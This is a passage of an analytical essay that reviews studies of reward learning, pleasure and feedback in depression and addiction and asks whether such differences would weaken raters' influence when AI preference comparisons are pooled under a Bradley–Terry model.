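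Smith, Taylor and colleagues (2022), in *Slower Learning Rates from Negative Outcomes in Substance Use Disorder*, used a model that can estimate ρ and β separately. Participants played 20 short games, and in each they had to learn how likely each of three options was to give a point. Trying an unfamiliar option gives information as well as a possible point, so the model assumes that people weigh the two against each other. Reward sensitivity affects only the value of the points, while choice consistency affects how closely people follow the overall balance of points and information.

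The 83 participants with substance use disorders, most of whom had used stimulants, valued the points about as much as the 48 controls did. Their average reward sensitivity was 4.25 at the start, against 4.30 for the controls, and 4.71 against 4.50 a year later, with a spread of about 1.5. Their choices were somewhat less consistent both times (2.20 against 2.57, then 2.44 against 2.71), but the main analysis did not support a lasting difference. Most of the participants with substance use disorders were in a residential or outpatient programme when the study began, and on average they had been abstinent for about three months, so people who are still using drugs might respond differently. Still, the two studies together give little reason to think that addiction makes ordinary rewards much less valuable.

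### Learning from bad outcomes

In the experiment with coloured circles, the cocaine group's learning rate after losses was 0.055 lower than the controls' (95% interval 0.004 to 0.103). Lim and colleagues describe this as a selective problem with negative feedback, but their data also fit a more general problem with learning from feedback. The estimated difference after wins was larger, at 0.078, though its interval just included zero. The cocaine group chose the better circle 58% of the time when playing for wins, against 73% for controls, and 54% against 64% when avoiding losses, so the gap was no smaller for wins.

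A larger experiment also suggests a general learning problem. Lim, Cardinal and colleagues (2019), in *Impairments in reinforcement learning do not explain enhanced habit formation*, had 70 people with cocaine use disorder and 55 controls learn which button earned points for each of six animal pictures. The best-fitting model had a single learning rate for all outcomes, which was 0.035 lower in the cocaine group (95% interval 0.010 to 0.064). The groups did not clearly differ in how strongly learned values drove their choices.

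Smith and colleagues found that people with substance use disorders learned more slowly than controls specifically from losses, which in these games meant earning no point. Their average learning rate after a loss was 0.39, compared with 0.43 in controls, and a year later the rates were 0.35 and 0.39. The difference is small, roughly a quarter of the spread within each group, but it persisted. Pike and Robinson's simulation suggested the opposite for mood and anxiety disorders, with patients learning slightly faster from punishment. About half of the people with substance use disorders had also had major depression at some point, so the two patterns could partly cancel out in the same person.

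### How the same people can learn both slowly and quickly

Kanen, Ersche and colleagues (2019), in *Computational modelling reveals contrasting effects on reinforcement learning and cognitive flexibility*, reported nearly the reverse. Their 18 stimulant users learned faster from negative feedback than 19 controls did, and more slowly from positive feedback. Participants had to learn which of two pictures was correct. Correct choices usually produced a green smiling face, but about 15% produced a misleading red frown. After 10 to 15 correct choices, the other picture became correct.

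Lim and colleagues' 2021 paper includes a second experiment that helps explain the conflict. It used the same sample of stimulant users, but this time they played for money and the better picture never changed. Their learning rate from losses was 0.452 lower than that of controls, on a scale from 0 to 1. Because the sample was the same, the drugs they took and their years of use cannot explain why the two results are opposite. Neither can the choice of model, since Lim and colleagues tried the model that Kanen and colleagues had used and still found slower learning.

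The remaining possible explanation is the difference between the tasks. Learning slowly from losses keeps people on a bad option too long when the better option never changes, but learning quickly can be a mistake when misleading frowns are common. Suppose someone expects the correct picture to succeed 85% of the time. After one misleading frown, a learning rate of 0.2 lowers that expectation to 68%, but a rate of 0.7 lowers it to about 26%, and they may well abandon the correct picture. The stimulant users switched away after misleading frowns more often than controls. They may have had trouble using negative feedback in both tasks, without being generally slow or quick to learn from it.

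Two other studies used tasks with reversals. *Computational analysis of probabilistic reversal learning deficits in male subjects* (Bağci, Düsmez and colleagues, 2022) found that 28 men with alcohol use disorder learned faster from negative feedback than 27 controls and chose less consistently. The men often switched after one instance of negative feedback or none, but were slightly more likely than controls to stay after several in a row, when switching would have made more sense. *Computational modelling of reinforcement learning and functional neuroimaging of probabilistic reversal* (Zühlsdorff, Verdejo-Román and colleagues, 2023) found no difference in learning rates between 18 controls and either 18 people with gambling disorder or 20 with cocaine use disorder.

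| Study | People with the disorder | Does the better option change? | Learning from bad outcomes | How strongly values guide choices |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lim and colleagues, 2021, first sample | 44, cocaine | No | Slower | Less |
| Lim and colleagues, 2021, second sample | 18, stimulants | No | Slower | No clear difference |
| Lim and colleagues, 2019 | 70, cocaine | No | Slower for all outcomes | No clear difference |
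| Smith and colleagues | 83, mixed | Only between games | Slower | No clear lasting difference |
| Kanen and colleagues | 18, stimulants | Yes | Faster | No clear difference |
| Bağci and colleagues | 28, alcohol | Yes | Faster | Less |
| Zühlsdorff and colleagues | 20, cocaine; 18, gambling | Yes | No clear difference | No clear difference |

Studies found faster learning only in tasks with reversals and slower learning only in tasks without them. The feedback also differed, since Lim and colleagues used money in 2021 and the reversal tasks used faces. But Smith and colleagues found slower learning with coloured tokens and no monetary losses, so the reversals seem the more likely explanation.

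The task can't explain all of the disagreement, because Zühlsdorff and colleagues used reversals and found no difference. They suggest that years of use and length of abstinence may account for some of it. Participants in both of Lim and colleagues' 2021 samples were still using stimulants, whereas the men with alcohol use disorder had been abstinent for about 27 days. With groups of about 20 people, chance could also produce or hide a difference.

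Medication could also affect learning. Half of Lim and colleagues' first sample took methadone or buprenorphine, which are treatments for opioid dependence. In the second sample, one dose of pramipexole raised stimulant users' rate of learning from losses by 0.463, about as much as the original deficit, but lowered the rate in controls. In *Alcohol intoxication and negative mood similarly affect reward learning* (2025), a study of 160 people, drinking alcohol raised the rate of learning from rewards and had no detectable effect on learning from punishment. A rater's diagnosis may therefore be less informative than whether they are drinking, abstaining or taking medication when they rate.

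### Ratings of ordinary answers

None of these experiments involved rating AI answers, so any effect on ratings is an inference. Slow learning from bad outcomes might lead a rater to penalise bad answers less, but, as with depression, it should matter little when the two answers are side by side. A rater could dislike a rude answer as much as anyone and still be slow to expect rudeness from the same chatbot next time.

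The experiments do not entirely settle this, because the models did not separately measure how much people minded losses. Someone who minded them less could have looked like a slow learner. If people with an addiction do mind losses less, a rater with an addiction might see a smaller gap between a bad answer and a good one.

Slow learning could also matter when a rater talks to a chatbot and then scores the whole conversation. Suppose the first answer is excellent and the next three are bad. A rater with a learning rate of 0.30 would keep about 34% of the good first impression. A rater whose rate was lower by 0.055, the difference Lim and colleagues found for losses, would keep 43%. The slower rater would be somewhat too generous, but would probably still notice that the conversation had gone badly.

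Lower choice consistency would affect a wider range of ratings, because it would look like a weaker preference in every comparison a rater makes. But only two of the seven comparisons in the table clearly show it, so there is less reason to expect it in raters with addictions than to expect slow learning in stable tasks.

### Ratings of drug-related answers

When answers involve drugs, addiction could instead make preferences stronger. Robinson and Berridge report that drug cues capture the attention of people with addictions, and that vivid mental images of drug use can trigger wanting. A rater with alcohol use disorder who compares two short stories might be drawn to the one with a lovingly described glass of whisky. If this widened their utility gap between the stories, pooling would give their preference more weight, even if they were trying to quit drinking and would rather not have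 read about whisky.

Someone in recovery might instead strongly prefer the story without the whisky. The effect may also depend on where the person works. Robinson and Berridge note that flight attendants who smoke typically feel no craving for most of a long flight, when they know they can't smoke, but start to feel it as landing approaches. A rater in a supervised office might likewise be less affected than one working from home with alcohol in the kitchen.

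## Whether people who respond less to reward also give different ratings

Most of the experiments on depression and addiction tested how people choose when they can win money or points. A rater usually earns the same whichever answer they pick. So a person who cares less than most about winning 50 pence could still rate answers the same way as everyone else.

People can do at least four things with a reward. They can learn from it, as players do when they work out which picture pays more often. They can look forward to it, or say afterwards how much they enjoyed it. They can also give one to somebody else to teach them, as a parent does by praising a child for sharing. The laboratory results on depression mostly concern learning. Rating is more like reporting enjoyment and teaching, because raters judge something they have just read and often know that a model will learn from their judgement.

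### Wanting a snack and liking it

*Blunted anticipation, but not consummation, of food rewards in depression* (Schulz, Klaus and colleagues, 2026) compared anticipation with enjoyment in the same people. In the study, 52 patients with major depression and 51 healthy controls rated snacks, including cookies and raisins, first from a picture, then when the food was in front of them, and then as they tasted it. Each time, they rated how much they wanted the snack, from 0 to 100, and how much they liked it, from −100 to 100.

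| Rating | Patients minus controls, from the picture (95% interval) | Patients minus controls, with the food present (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Wanting | −5.17 (−10.10 to −0.15) | 1.56 (−3.27 to 6.40) |
| Liking | 0.21 (−6.54 to 6.96) | 2.87 (−2.10 to 7.84) |

After seeing only a picture of the snacks, patients wanted them about five points less than healthy controls did (p = 0.046). That difference disappeared once the food arrived, mainly because controls' wanting fell by almost six points, while patients' rose by about one. The controls seem to have expected slightly too much of the snacks.

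Patients did not report liking the food less than controls did at either stage (p = 0.26 once they could taste it). The interval for the tasting stage puts their average liking at most about 2 points below that of controls. By comparison, Schulz and colleagues put "neutral" and "like slightly" 6.2 points apart.

The researchers also tested whether patients' ratings dropped more than controls' between seeing a picture of the food and tasting it, as they would if patients could look forward to food but not enjoy it. The data were about 9 times more likely if patients had no extra drop in liking than if they had one, and the ratio for wanting was about 16. The evidence that depression reduces wanting before tasting was much weaker, with a Bayes factor of 2.19.

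The evidence of reduced wanting was stronger for anhedonia. Participants with higher anhedonia scores wanted the snacks less when they saw the picture (Bayes factor 17.75), but did not like them less when they tasted them. The anhedonia questionnaire is meant to measure capacity for pleasure, but people answer it by remembering or imagining pleasant situations. Schulz and colleagues therefore argue that it measures what people expect to enjoy more than what they do enjoy.

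Reading two answers before rating them is more like tasting a cookie than looking at a picture of one. If the result holds for text, a rater with depression should enjoy reading a funny answer about as much as anyone else, even if they wouldn't have looked for it.

Some ratings, however, depend on anticipation. To choose between two plans for a weekend away, a rater has to imagine the weekend, and depression might make both plans seem less appealing. The same could apply to recipes, book recommendations or advice about making friends. Low anticipation might also make people read less carefully, since a rater who expects little from a long answer has less reason to finish it.

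A more serious problem with applying the result to comparisons is that Schulz and colleagues compared patients' and controls' average liking across all the snacks, while the Bradley–Terry model depends on the gap between two options. The whole sample liked cookies about 43 points more than raisins. If patients had liked cookies somewhat less than controls did, and raisins more by the same amount, their average would have been the same but their gap smaller. The finding is good evidence against a general loss of pleasure in food, but weaker evidence that patients' preferences between foods are as strong as other people's.

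### Habits in using rating scales

A person might enjoy an answer and still give it a low score, because people use rating scales differently. Some give everything low scores, and others avoid the ends of the scale. If depression made either habit more common, it could change ratings without changing enjoyment.

The snack ratings are some evidence against the idea that patients rate everything lower. When patients saw the pictures, they gave lower scores for wanting but not for liking. A general habit of rating low would have lowered both scores.

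People with depression might also use the ends of a rating scale more than others do, though the evidence is indirect. Sehgal, Folk and colleagues (2026), in *Depression Symptoms and Relational Patterns in 187k ChatGPT Histories*, found that people with at least moderate symptoms of depression used more absolutist words, such as "always" and "never", when they wrote to ChatGPT (4.33 per 1,000 words, against 3.68 for people with fewer symptoms). The difference is small, and someone who writes "always" won't necessarily rate an answer 10 out of 10. But if the habit did carry over to ratings, the preferences of people with depression would look stronger than other people's.

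The effect of such habits depends on what a company asks its raters. Suppose a typical rater scores two answers 8 and 6. A rater who marks everything down might give them 6 and 4, while one who stays near the middle might give them 6 and 5. All three would pick the same answer if the company only asked which was better. If it also asked how much better, the rater who stays near the middle would seem to have a weaker preference, even if all three preferred the answer equally strongly.

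### Giving rewards in order to teach

Raters also teach, in the sense that their choices change what a model does. In *People Teach With Rewards and Punishments as Communication, Not Reinforcements*, Ho, Cushman and colleagues (2019) asked what people are trying to do when they teach with rewards. Teachers might be offering an incentive, assuming the learner will try to collect as much reward as possible. Or they might be sending a message, such as "that was the right move", and expecting the learner to work out what they want.

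To find out which, the researchers had people train cartoon dogs to walk along a path to a house without stepping into the garden. Each participant saw 24 dogs take one step each and responded to every step with a slider that ran from a mild electric shock, through scolding, doing nothing and praise, to "a few delicious treats".

A teacher can reward every correct step when using rewards to send messages, but not when offering them as incentives. A dog that only wanted treats could walk forward for a treat, step back and walk forward again, and never go into the house. To prevent this, the teacher would have to save the treats for the end or punish the backward steps heavily.

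Of the 39 participants in the analysis, 36 gave feedback that a treat-seeking dog could exploit in this way. For example, a dog could walk along the path, return to its starting point through the garden, and repeat the trip for ever. Feedback on each step could range from −1 to 1, and the total for the round trip averaged 1.20, so the dog would have gained reward by repeatedly trampling the garden.

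Ho and colleagues repeated the experiment with 80 more people. Half used a scale with only physical rewards and punishments, and half used one with only praise and scolding. In the first group, 36 of 40 people gave exploitable feedback, as did 35 of 40 in the second. In further experiments, participants taught learners whose behaviour changed over time, and still used rewards mainly as messages.

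If raters work the same way, their feedback need not reflect how much they enjoy an answer, because they can judge that it is good without enjoying it. Participants also put the slider within 0.05 of one of its five labelled points in 79% of responses, which suggests they were mostly choosing among a few messages instead of reporting a finely graded feeling.

But the researchers had told participants what the dogs should learn. Raters who check facts or follow detailed guidelines have a similar target, but a rater choosing which of two poems they prefer has only their own response to go on, so a dulled response could matter there. Also, 16 of the 39 participants rewarded almost any step onto the path, even in the wrong direction, so not everyone was signalling which steps were correct. Neither theory had predicted this.

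Ho, MacGlashan and colleagues (2017) argue in *Social Is Special* that feedback from other people works best when the learner treats it as information about how good an action is. A reward model does this to some extent, since it treats each choice as evidence about the answers' underlying utilities. But it cannot distinguish between a rater who chose an answer because they enjoyed it and one who chose it because they thought the company wanted it.

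### Fairness, generosity and punishment in economic games

Depression can nevertheless change how people reward and punish others. *A review of neuroeconomic gameplay in psychiatric disorders* (Robson, Repetto and colleagues, 2019) covers studies of games in which players share money. In the ultimatum game, one player proposes how to split a sum and the other accepts or rejects the offer. Rejecting it leaves both with nothing, so the second player has to give up money to punish a low offer.

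In several studies, patients with depression rejected unfair offers more often than controls did, and those with more severe symptoms rejected the most. In one clinical sample, patients also rejected fair and even generous offers more often. Other studies found no difference, or found that people with depressive symptoms accepted unfair offers more often, but most of these involved milder depression or people without a diagnosis. When patients made the offers, they tended to be more generous than controls.

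In one brain-imaging study in the review, controls showed increasing activity in several areas involved in reward, including the nucleus accumbens, as offers became fairer, but patients showed it in only one of them. The nucleus accumbens response was weaker in people with more anhedonia. Despite these differences in brain activity, patients and controls did not detectably differ in how often they accepted or rejected offers.

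A trust game produced a result closer to what the premise predicts. In *Impaired social decision making in patients with major depressive disorder* (Zhang, Sun and Lee, 2012), 50 women with depression and 49 without played 96 rounds against a computer that they believed was a series of real investors. In each round, the participant received money that grew in value, and the investor asked for 20%, 50% or 80% of it back. Only the participant knew the full amount, so she could return more than the investor had asked for, or secretly return less and risk losing everything if caught.

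| | Women with depression | Women without depression |
|---|---|---|
| Returned less than asked, all rounds | 25% | 37% |
| Returned more than asked, all rounds | 8% | 16% |
| Returned less when asked for 80% | 33% | 49% |
| Returned more when asked for 20% | 12% | 24% |

The women without depression often rewarded investors who asked for little and cheated those who asked for a lot. The women with depression did both less often, and returned exactly what the investor had asked for in about two-thirds of rounds, compared with just under half for the others. If raters with depression similarly responded less to the difference between good and bad answers, their preferences would look weaker.

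However, cheating a greedy investor also earned the participant money. Someone who cares less about money has less reason to cheat, whatever they think of the investor, and someone who fears punishment might not risk it. A rater's choice of rating usually brings neither extra money nor punishment. Other trust games in Robson and colleagues' review gave a different result, with people who had recovered from depression returning more money than controls.

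The results for the prisoner's dilemma, in which two players each decide whether to cooperate or act selfishly, are also mixed. Patients were less cooperative than controls in some studies, but in one sample of people without diagnoses, those with more depressive symptoms cooperated for longer with a cooperative partner. Robson and colleagues think that differences in severity, medication and the design of the games may explain some of the conflicting results. The games show that depression can affect how people treat one another, but they give little reason to expect weaker preferences in particular.

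### Warmth and hostility in parents

Many studies have looked at how depression affects the feedback parents give their children. *Maternal depression and parenting behavior* (Lovejoy, Graczyk and colleagues, 2000) combined 46 studies in which researchers watched mothers with their children. On average, mothers with depression were more hostile (a standardised difference of 0.40), more withdrawn (0.29) and slightly less likely to engage with their child in a pleasant or affectionate way (0.16), according to the National Research Council and Institute of Medicine's *Depression in Parents, Parenting, and Children* (2009).

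The difference in affection is the smallest of these, at 0.16, which means that a randomly chosen mother with depression would be less affectionate than a randomly chosen mother without it only about 55% of the time. Yet if depressed mothers found their children's smiles and successes less rewarding, we would expect affection to suffer most.

Most later research also finds that depression affects parenting, but the size of the effect varies. *Association between maternal depression and maternal sensitivity* (2018), another meta-analysis, found a correlation of −0.35 between depression and sensitive parenting in studies that compared depressed mothers with a control group, but only −0.11 in studies of a single group of mothers. *Maternal depression substantially compromises parenting quality* (2025), Wolters Kluwer's announcement of a newer review, reports that 97% of observational studies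 from the past decade linked maternal depression to negative parenting, though that figure does not show how large the differences were.

In the 28 studies that *Effects of paternal depression on fathers' parenting behaviors* combined, depressed fathers were also somewhat less positive and more negative with their children than other fathers. The differences were small, and they were similar whether researchers observed the fathers or asked them. If people with depression simply rated themselves harshly, the differences should have been larger in the studies that relied on fathers' own reports.

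Some of depression's effect on parenting may come from a lack of energy. Esposito, Manian and colleagues (2017), in *Response to Infant Cry in Clinically Depressed and Non-Depressed Mothers*, filmed 30 mothers with depression and 30 without at home with their babies. While their babies cried, the mothers with depression spent less time touching them (14% of the crying time, against 29%) and less time feeding and rocking them. But the two groups did not differ significantly in how long they looked at, talked to, kissed or smiled at their babies. Clicking on the better of two answers takes much less effort than rocking a baby, although reading both carefully takes some.

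Only one of these studies measured both response to reward and parenting in the same people. In *Exploring Neural Markers of Reward and Loss Processing and Problematic Parenting Styles*, Suor, Mueller and colleagues (2025) studied 136 mothers, 81 of whom had a history of depression. They recorded electrical activity from the mothers' scalps while the mothers guessed which of two doors hid a prize. A correct guess won 50 cents and a wrong one lost 25 cents. The mothers also completed a questionnaire about their own parenting.

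Mothers with more depressive symptoms reported being less warm towards their children. But mothers whose brains responded less to winning did not report significantly less warmth (p = 0.15), and the link between depression and warmth was not significantly stronger among them (p = 0.64). The test was weak because the response to winning was almost unrelated to depressive symptoms in this group (a correlation of −0.08). It is still the most direct evidence on whether a weaker response to reward makes people less warm, and it does not support the idea.

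Suor and colleagues did find that, among mothers whose brains responded weakly to losing money, those with more depressive symptoms reported a more controlling style of parenting. They found no such link among mothers with a strong response to losses, or when they used a history of depression in place of current symptoms. The study's measures of the response to winning and to losing were also closely related (a correlation of −0.80), so the finding needs to be repeated before anyone relies on it.

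Some of these differences outlast the illness, which is another reason to doubt that reward sensitivity explains them. According to the National Research Council and Institute of Medicine, parents' problems can persist after an episode of depression ends, and one study in Robson and colleagues' review found that patients kept rejecting unfair offers after therapy had improved their symptoms. Huys and colleagues' results suggested that lower reward sensitivity, by contrast, may last only as long as the illness.

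If the parenting results apply to ratings, they suggest harsher feedback more than weaker preferences. A rater who was equally harsh about both answers would still choose the same one. A rater who was harsh only about the bad answer would have a larger utility gap between the two answers than other raters, and the Bradley–Terry model would give their preference more weight.

### What anyone has measured in people who use or rate AI

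As of December 2026, no published study appears to have tested whether people with depression or anhedonia have weaker or less consistent preferences between AI answers, though two recent datasets come close.

Sehgal and colleagues collected 187,093 ChatGPT conversations from 766 people who had filled in a depression questionnaire. About a quarter of them (195) had at least moderate symptoms. In the conversations that the researchers checked for support-seeking, this group looked for support 11.3% of the time, compared with 5.3% for everyone else. They also talked more often about loneliness and problems with other people. The study did not report how people rated the replies, so it can't show whether this group's preferences were weaker. The results suggest that people with depression often want different things from a chatbot, and they might care a lot about how it responds when they are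 lonely.

Lubrano, Sayed and colleagues (2026) also collected preferences in *AttuneBench*. Eleven people in the US, five of whom reported at least one mental health diagnosis, had 200 conversations with AI models and filled in questionnaires that included a short measure of depression. For each turn, the participants compared the model's original reply, a second reply that took their preferences into account, and one they had written themselves.

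The researchers used these comparisons to test whether other AI models could predict people's preferences. They did not report whether participants with depression had weaker preferences. The models were worse at identifying the emotions of participants with a diagnosis (0.202) than of those without one (0.310). Yet the models predicted preferences best in the 40 conversations where the participant's mood got worse. If low mood made people choose more randomly, these preferences should have been harder to predict.

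That is only a hint, because a bad mood after one conversation is not depression, and the models picked the preferred reply in these conversations 56% of the time, when guessing would give 50%. The data are public, so anyone could check whether participants with higher depression scores chose less consistently. But with only eleven people, that check couldn't separate the effect of depression from other differences between them. Participants were also comparing their own writing with a model's, which raters don't normally do.

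Research on other traits shows that a rater's psychology can affect their ratings. *Beyond Consensus* (2026), a survey of disagreement between raters, reports that agreeable and conscientious people tend to give more lenient ratings, and that people's moral values affect what they find offensive. It also warns against assuming that every member of a group matches the group's average. *PluriHarms* (2026) found that demographic and psychological characteristics, and combinations of them, predicted how harmful people thought AI outputs were. Researchers could use the same method to study depression by adding a questionnaire.

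The second premise, that a changed response to reward affects ratings, is therefore unproven. It is most plausible when raters must judge an answer by imagining a future pleasure or by taste alone, and there is little reason to believe it for questions of fact.

### An experiment that could settle the question

A good test would need at least 133 people with depression and 133 without to reliably detect a difference as large as the average one found in laboratory tasks. Everyone would compare the same pairs of answers. In some pairs, one answer would contain a factual mistake. In others, both would be accurate, but one would be warmer, funnier or better written.

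A week later, participants would compare the same pairs again, with the answers in the opposite order. Researchers don't know in advance which joke a person prefers, but they can see whether the person picks the same one both times. In the Bradley–Terry model, someone with a utility gap of 2 between the two answers makes the same choice both times in 79% of pairs. If depression shrank the gap by a fifth, roughly the reduction in sensitivity that the laboratory difference implies, the figure would fall to 72%.

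The factual pairs would help show whether inconsistent choices come from weak preferences. If raters with depression were less consistent only when the answers differed in warmth or humour, weaker preferences would be the more likely explanation. If they were less consistent on the factual pairs as well, the cause would more likely be inattention or tiredness. The mistakes would have to be fairly hard to spot, or nearly everyone would get these pairs right and the comparison couldn't distinguish between the two explanations.

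Participants could also rate how much they expect to enjoy each answer from a one-line description, then how much they enjoyed it after reading it. This would repeat the snack experiment with text, and researchers could compare the gaps between answers as well as the averages. Half of the participants could choose the answer they personally preferred, and the other half the one they thought a chatbot should learn to give. If depression affected only personal preferences, a company could avoid much of the problem by asking raters what a chatbot should learn to say instead of what they prefer.

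The study would also need a separate measure of anhedonia, and attention checks so that careless participants did not look like depressed ones. A third group, people with alcohol use disorder, could compare stories with and without drinking, to test whether addiction strengthens some preferences. Retesting patients after they recovered would show whether any difference in their ratings lasted beyond the illness.

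## What it means for a group's preferences to be underweighted

Nobody has yet shown that depression shrinks the difference people see between two AI answers. According to the third premise, if it did, pooling everyone's choices would give people with depression less weight. They would certainly have less weight than other raters, but whether they would have less than they should depends on how much influence a weak preference ought to have.

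### Two standards, and what pooling does instead

Write g for a rater's utility gap, u(A) − u(B). It is positive if they prefer answer A and negative if they prefer B. The summed-utility standard adds up the gaps:

A is better for the group if g₁ + g₂ + … + gₙ > 0

One rater who prefers A by 2 therefore balances four who prefer B by 0.5. The equal-say standard adds up only the signs of the gaps, +1 for everyone who prefers A and −1 for everyone who prefers B:

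A is better for the group if sign(g₁) + sign(g₂) + … + sign(gₙ) > 0

This is majority rule, so a rater who prefers A by 2 balances only one who prefers B by 0.5.

Both standards have roots in voting theory. *Mapping Social Choice Theory to RLHF* (Dai and Fleisig, 2024) explains that theorists judge a voting rule either by whether its results satisfy certain principles, such as respecting majorities, or by how much benefit people lose when it picks the wrong winner. The equal-say standard fits the first approach, and the summed-utility standard fits the second. *Beyond RLHF and NLHF* (2025) proposes a standard for groups that is related to equal say, in which a group's influence should reflect its share of the population.

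When raters with equal say compare three or more answers, their majority preferences can form a cycle, which can't happen with only two. If a third of raters rank the answers A, B, C, another third B, C, A, and the rest C, A, B, then two-thirds prefer A to B, two-thirds prefer B to C, and two-thirds prefer C to A. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (Dong, Yu and Poupart, 2026) uses the same pattern to show that no set of scores can fit every comparison.

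Pooled training follows neither standard. Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026) prove in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* that fitting a Bradley–Terry model finds the scores whose predicted choice rates come closest to the pooled ones. With two answers the match can be exact, so A gets the higher score if raters pick it more than half the time. A rater with gap g picks A with probability σ(g) and B with probability 1 − σ(g). The difference between these probabilities is tanh(g/2), where tanh is an S-shaped curve running from −1 to 1. The rule for pooled training is therefore:

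A gets the higher score if tanh(g₁/2) + tanh(g₂/2) + … + tanh(gₙ/2) > 0

We call each term in these sums the rater's pull. The table compares the three rules. We halved the summed-utility figures so that they match the pooling figures when gaps are very small.

| Utility gap | Picks preferred answer | Pull under equal say | Pull under pooling | Pull under summed utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 62% | 1 | 0.24 | 0.25 |
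| 1 | 73% | 1 | 0.46 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 88% | 1 | 0.76 | 1 |
| 4 | 98% | 1 | 0.96 | 2 |
| 8 | Nearly 100% | 1 | 1.00 | 4 |

Pooling is close to adding up raters' utilities when preferences are weak, and close to giving each rater an equal say when they are strong. This compromise follows from the shape of the logistic curve, not from an ethical choice by developers. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) makes the general point that the result of pooling comparisons from people who disagree depends on the rule for combining them, so it is not a neutral "human preference".

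When ratings are pooled, a rater with a gap of 0.5 gets 32% of the weight of a rater with a gap of 2. That is too little if the standard is equal say, which would give them 100%, and slightly too much if the standard is summed utility, which would give them 25%.

### Some worked cases

These differences in pull can change which answer wins. The table shows four imaginary pools of raters. The last column gives each pool's average utility gap, which is positive when summed utility favours A.

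| Prefer A | Prefer B | Pooled rate for A | Equal say favours | Average gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60%, by 2 | 40%, by 2 | 58% | A | 0.40 |
| 60%, by 2 | 40%, by 0.5 | 68% | A | 1.00 |
| 40%, by 2 | 60%, by 0.5 | 58% | B | 0.50 |
| 30%, by 4 | 70%, by 1.5 | 42% | B | 0.15 |

In the top two rows, the same people prefer the same answers, but the strength of preference among the 40% who prefer B falls from 2 to 0.5. This raises the pooled rate for A from 58% to 68%. The change is irrelevant under the equal-say standard because the split is still 60 to 40, but it makes A a better choice for the group under the summed-utility standard, since those who prefer B now lose less when A is chosen.

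A wins in both of those pools whichever standard one uses. But when 60% of raters prefer B by only 0.5, they lose to a minority who prefer A by 2. That should worry anyone who thinks each rater deserves an equal say. Someone who favours summed utility would see nothing wrong, because the minority gains more from A than the majority loses.

In the bottom row, 70% of raters prefer B by 1.5 and 30% prefer A by 4. When their comparisons are pooled, B wins 58% of them, although A has the higher average utility. The minority's preference is more than twice as strong, but each minority rater has only about one and a half times the pull of a majority rater (0.96 against 0.64), because a person who already picks A 98% of the time can hardly pick it more often.

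Sensitivities of 0.5 and 2 make the arithmetic easy to follow, but they differ far more than the evidence on depression supports. The average difference in laboratory tasks implied a reduction of about a fifth, which would shrink a gap of 2 to 1.6. A rater with a gap of 1.6 has 87% of the pull of a rater with a gap of 2. If the 40% who preferred B in the first pool had gaps of 1.6 instead of 2, the pooled rate for A would rise from 58% to 60%.

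The effect in a real pool would be even smaller, because most raters would not have depression. Suppose 74 of 1,000 raters had it, matching the share of US adults with a recent episode, and all 74 preferred B by 1.6 instead of 2. The pooled rate for A would rise by about 0.4 percentage points. That could change the winner only if the two answers were almost tied.

If people with depression split between A and B in the same proportions as other raters, giving them less weight cannot change which answer wins. Underweighting would matter most in conversations where their preferences differ, perhaps those about loneliness, which Sehgal and colleagues found more often in the ChatGPT histories of people with more symptoms.

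Addiction could instead increase a rater's pull. If a craving raised their preference for the story with the whisky from 1 to 4, their pull would roughly double, from 0.46 to 0.96. Under equal say their influence would not change, and under summed utility it would quadruple.

### How pooling discounts confident raters

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2025), in *The Sign Estimator*, judge outcomes by average utility, which is equivalent to the summed-utility standard. They argue that pooling gives too little weight to people with strong preferences. In their simplest example, most raters prefer one answer by 1 unit of utility, and the rest prefer another by a larger amount, M.

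Suppose 70% of raters prefer one answer by 1 and the other 30% prefer the alternative by M. If M is 3, the majority's answer wins 53% of comparisons, even though the average gap favours the minority's answer by 0.2. If M rises to 100, the average gap favours the minority's answer by 29.3, but the majority's answer still wins 51%. A rater's pull on the result is the probability that they choose their preferred answer minus the probability that they choose the other. Each majority rater has a pull of 0.46 and no minority rater can have a pull above 1, so the majority's answer wins because 70 × 0.46 is more than 30 × 1. Once about 68.4% of raters prefer an answer by 1, it wins most comparisons however strongly the others prefer the alternative.

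Pooling and summed utility disagree here as long as the majority also makes up less than M/(1 + M) of the pool, which is 75% when M is 3. Aouad and colleagues state a stricter limit of 1 − 1/M, but that leaves no possible majority at M = 3, and their own derivation gives M/(1 + M).

A reward model learns from thousands of pairs of answers, and a rater's utility gap will be large for some pairs and small for others. To find a rater's weight over the whole dataset, Aouad and colleagues describe each answer by a list of features, which might include its length or warmth. A second list, θ, gives how much the rater cares about each feature. If X is the list of differences in features between two answers, the rater's utility gap is X·θ, the sum of each difference multiplied by the rater's value for that feature.

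Aouad and colleagues then assume that the differences X follow a bell curve, and prove that pooled training learns a single list of values proportional to

the average over raters of w(θ) × θ, where w(θ) is the average over pairs of σ′(X·θ)

Here σ′ is the slope of the logistic curve, which is 0.25 at a gap of zero, about 0.10 at a gap of 2 and about 0.02 at a gap of 4. If w were the same for everyone, training would recover the plain average of raters' values, as the summed-utility standard requires. But raters with stronger preferences have larger gaps, where the curve is flatter, so their w is smaller.

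This result can show how much influence a rater with anhedonia would have. Take two raters who care about the features in the same proportions, so that one simply cares less about all of them. Let s be the overall size of a rater's values, which plays the part of reward sensitivity. With features scaled to have a standard deviation of 1, the rater's pull is

pull = s × (average of σ′(sZ)), where Z follows the standard bell curve

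For s = 2, the average slope w is 0.151 and the pull is 0.30. For s = 0.5, w is 0.236 and the pull is 0.12. Each unit of the less sensitive rater's preference counts for more because their w is larger, but they have only a quarter as many units, so their pull is 39% of the other rater's.

| Sensitivity, s | Pull under pooling | Relative to s = 2 | Summed utility would give | Equal say would give |
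|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.12 | 39% | 25% | 100% |
| 1 | 0.21 | 68% | 50% | 100% |
| 1.6 | 0.27 | 90% | 80% | 100% |
| 2 | 0.30 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 4 | 0.36 | 120% | 200% | 100% |
| 8 | 0.39 | 129% | 400% | 100% |

These pulls are averages over many pairs, so they are on a different scale from the pulls for a single pair. A rater with a sensitivity of 1.6, a fifth below 2, would have about 90% of the usual pull, so their loss would be modest even by the equal-say standard.

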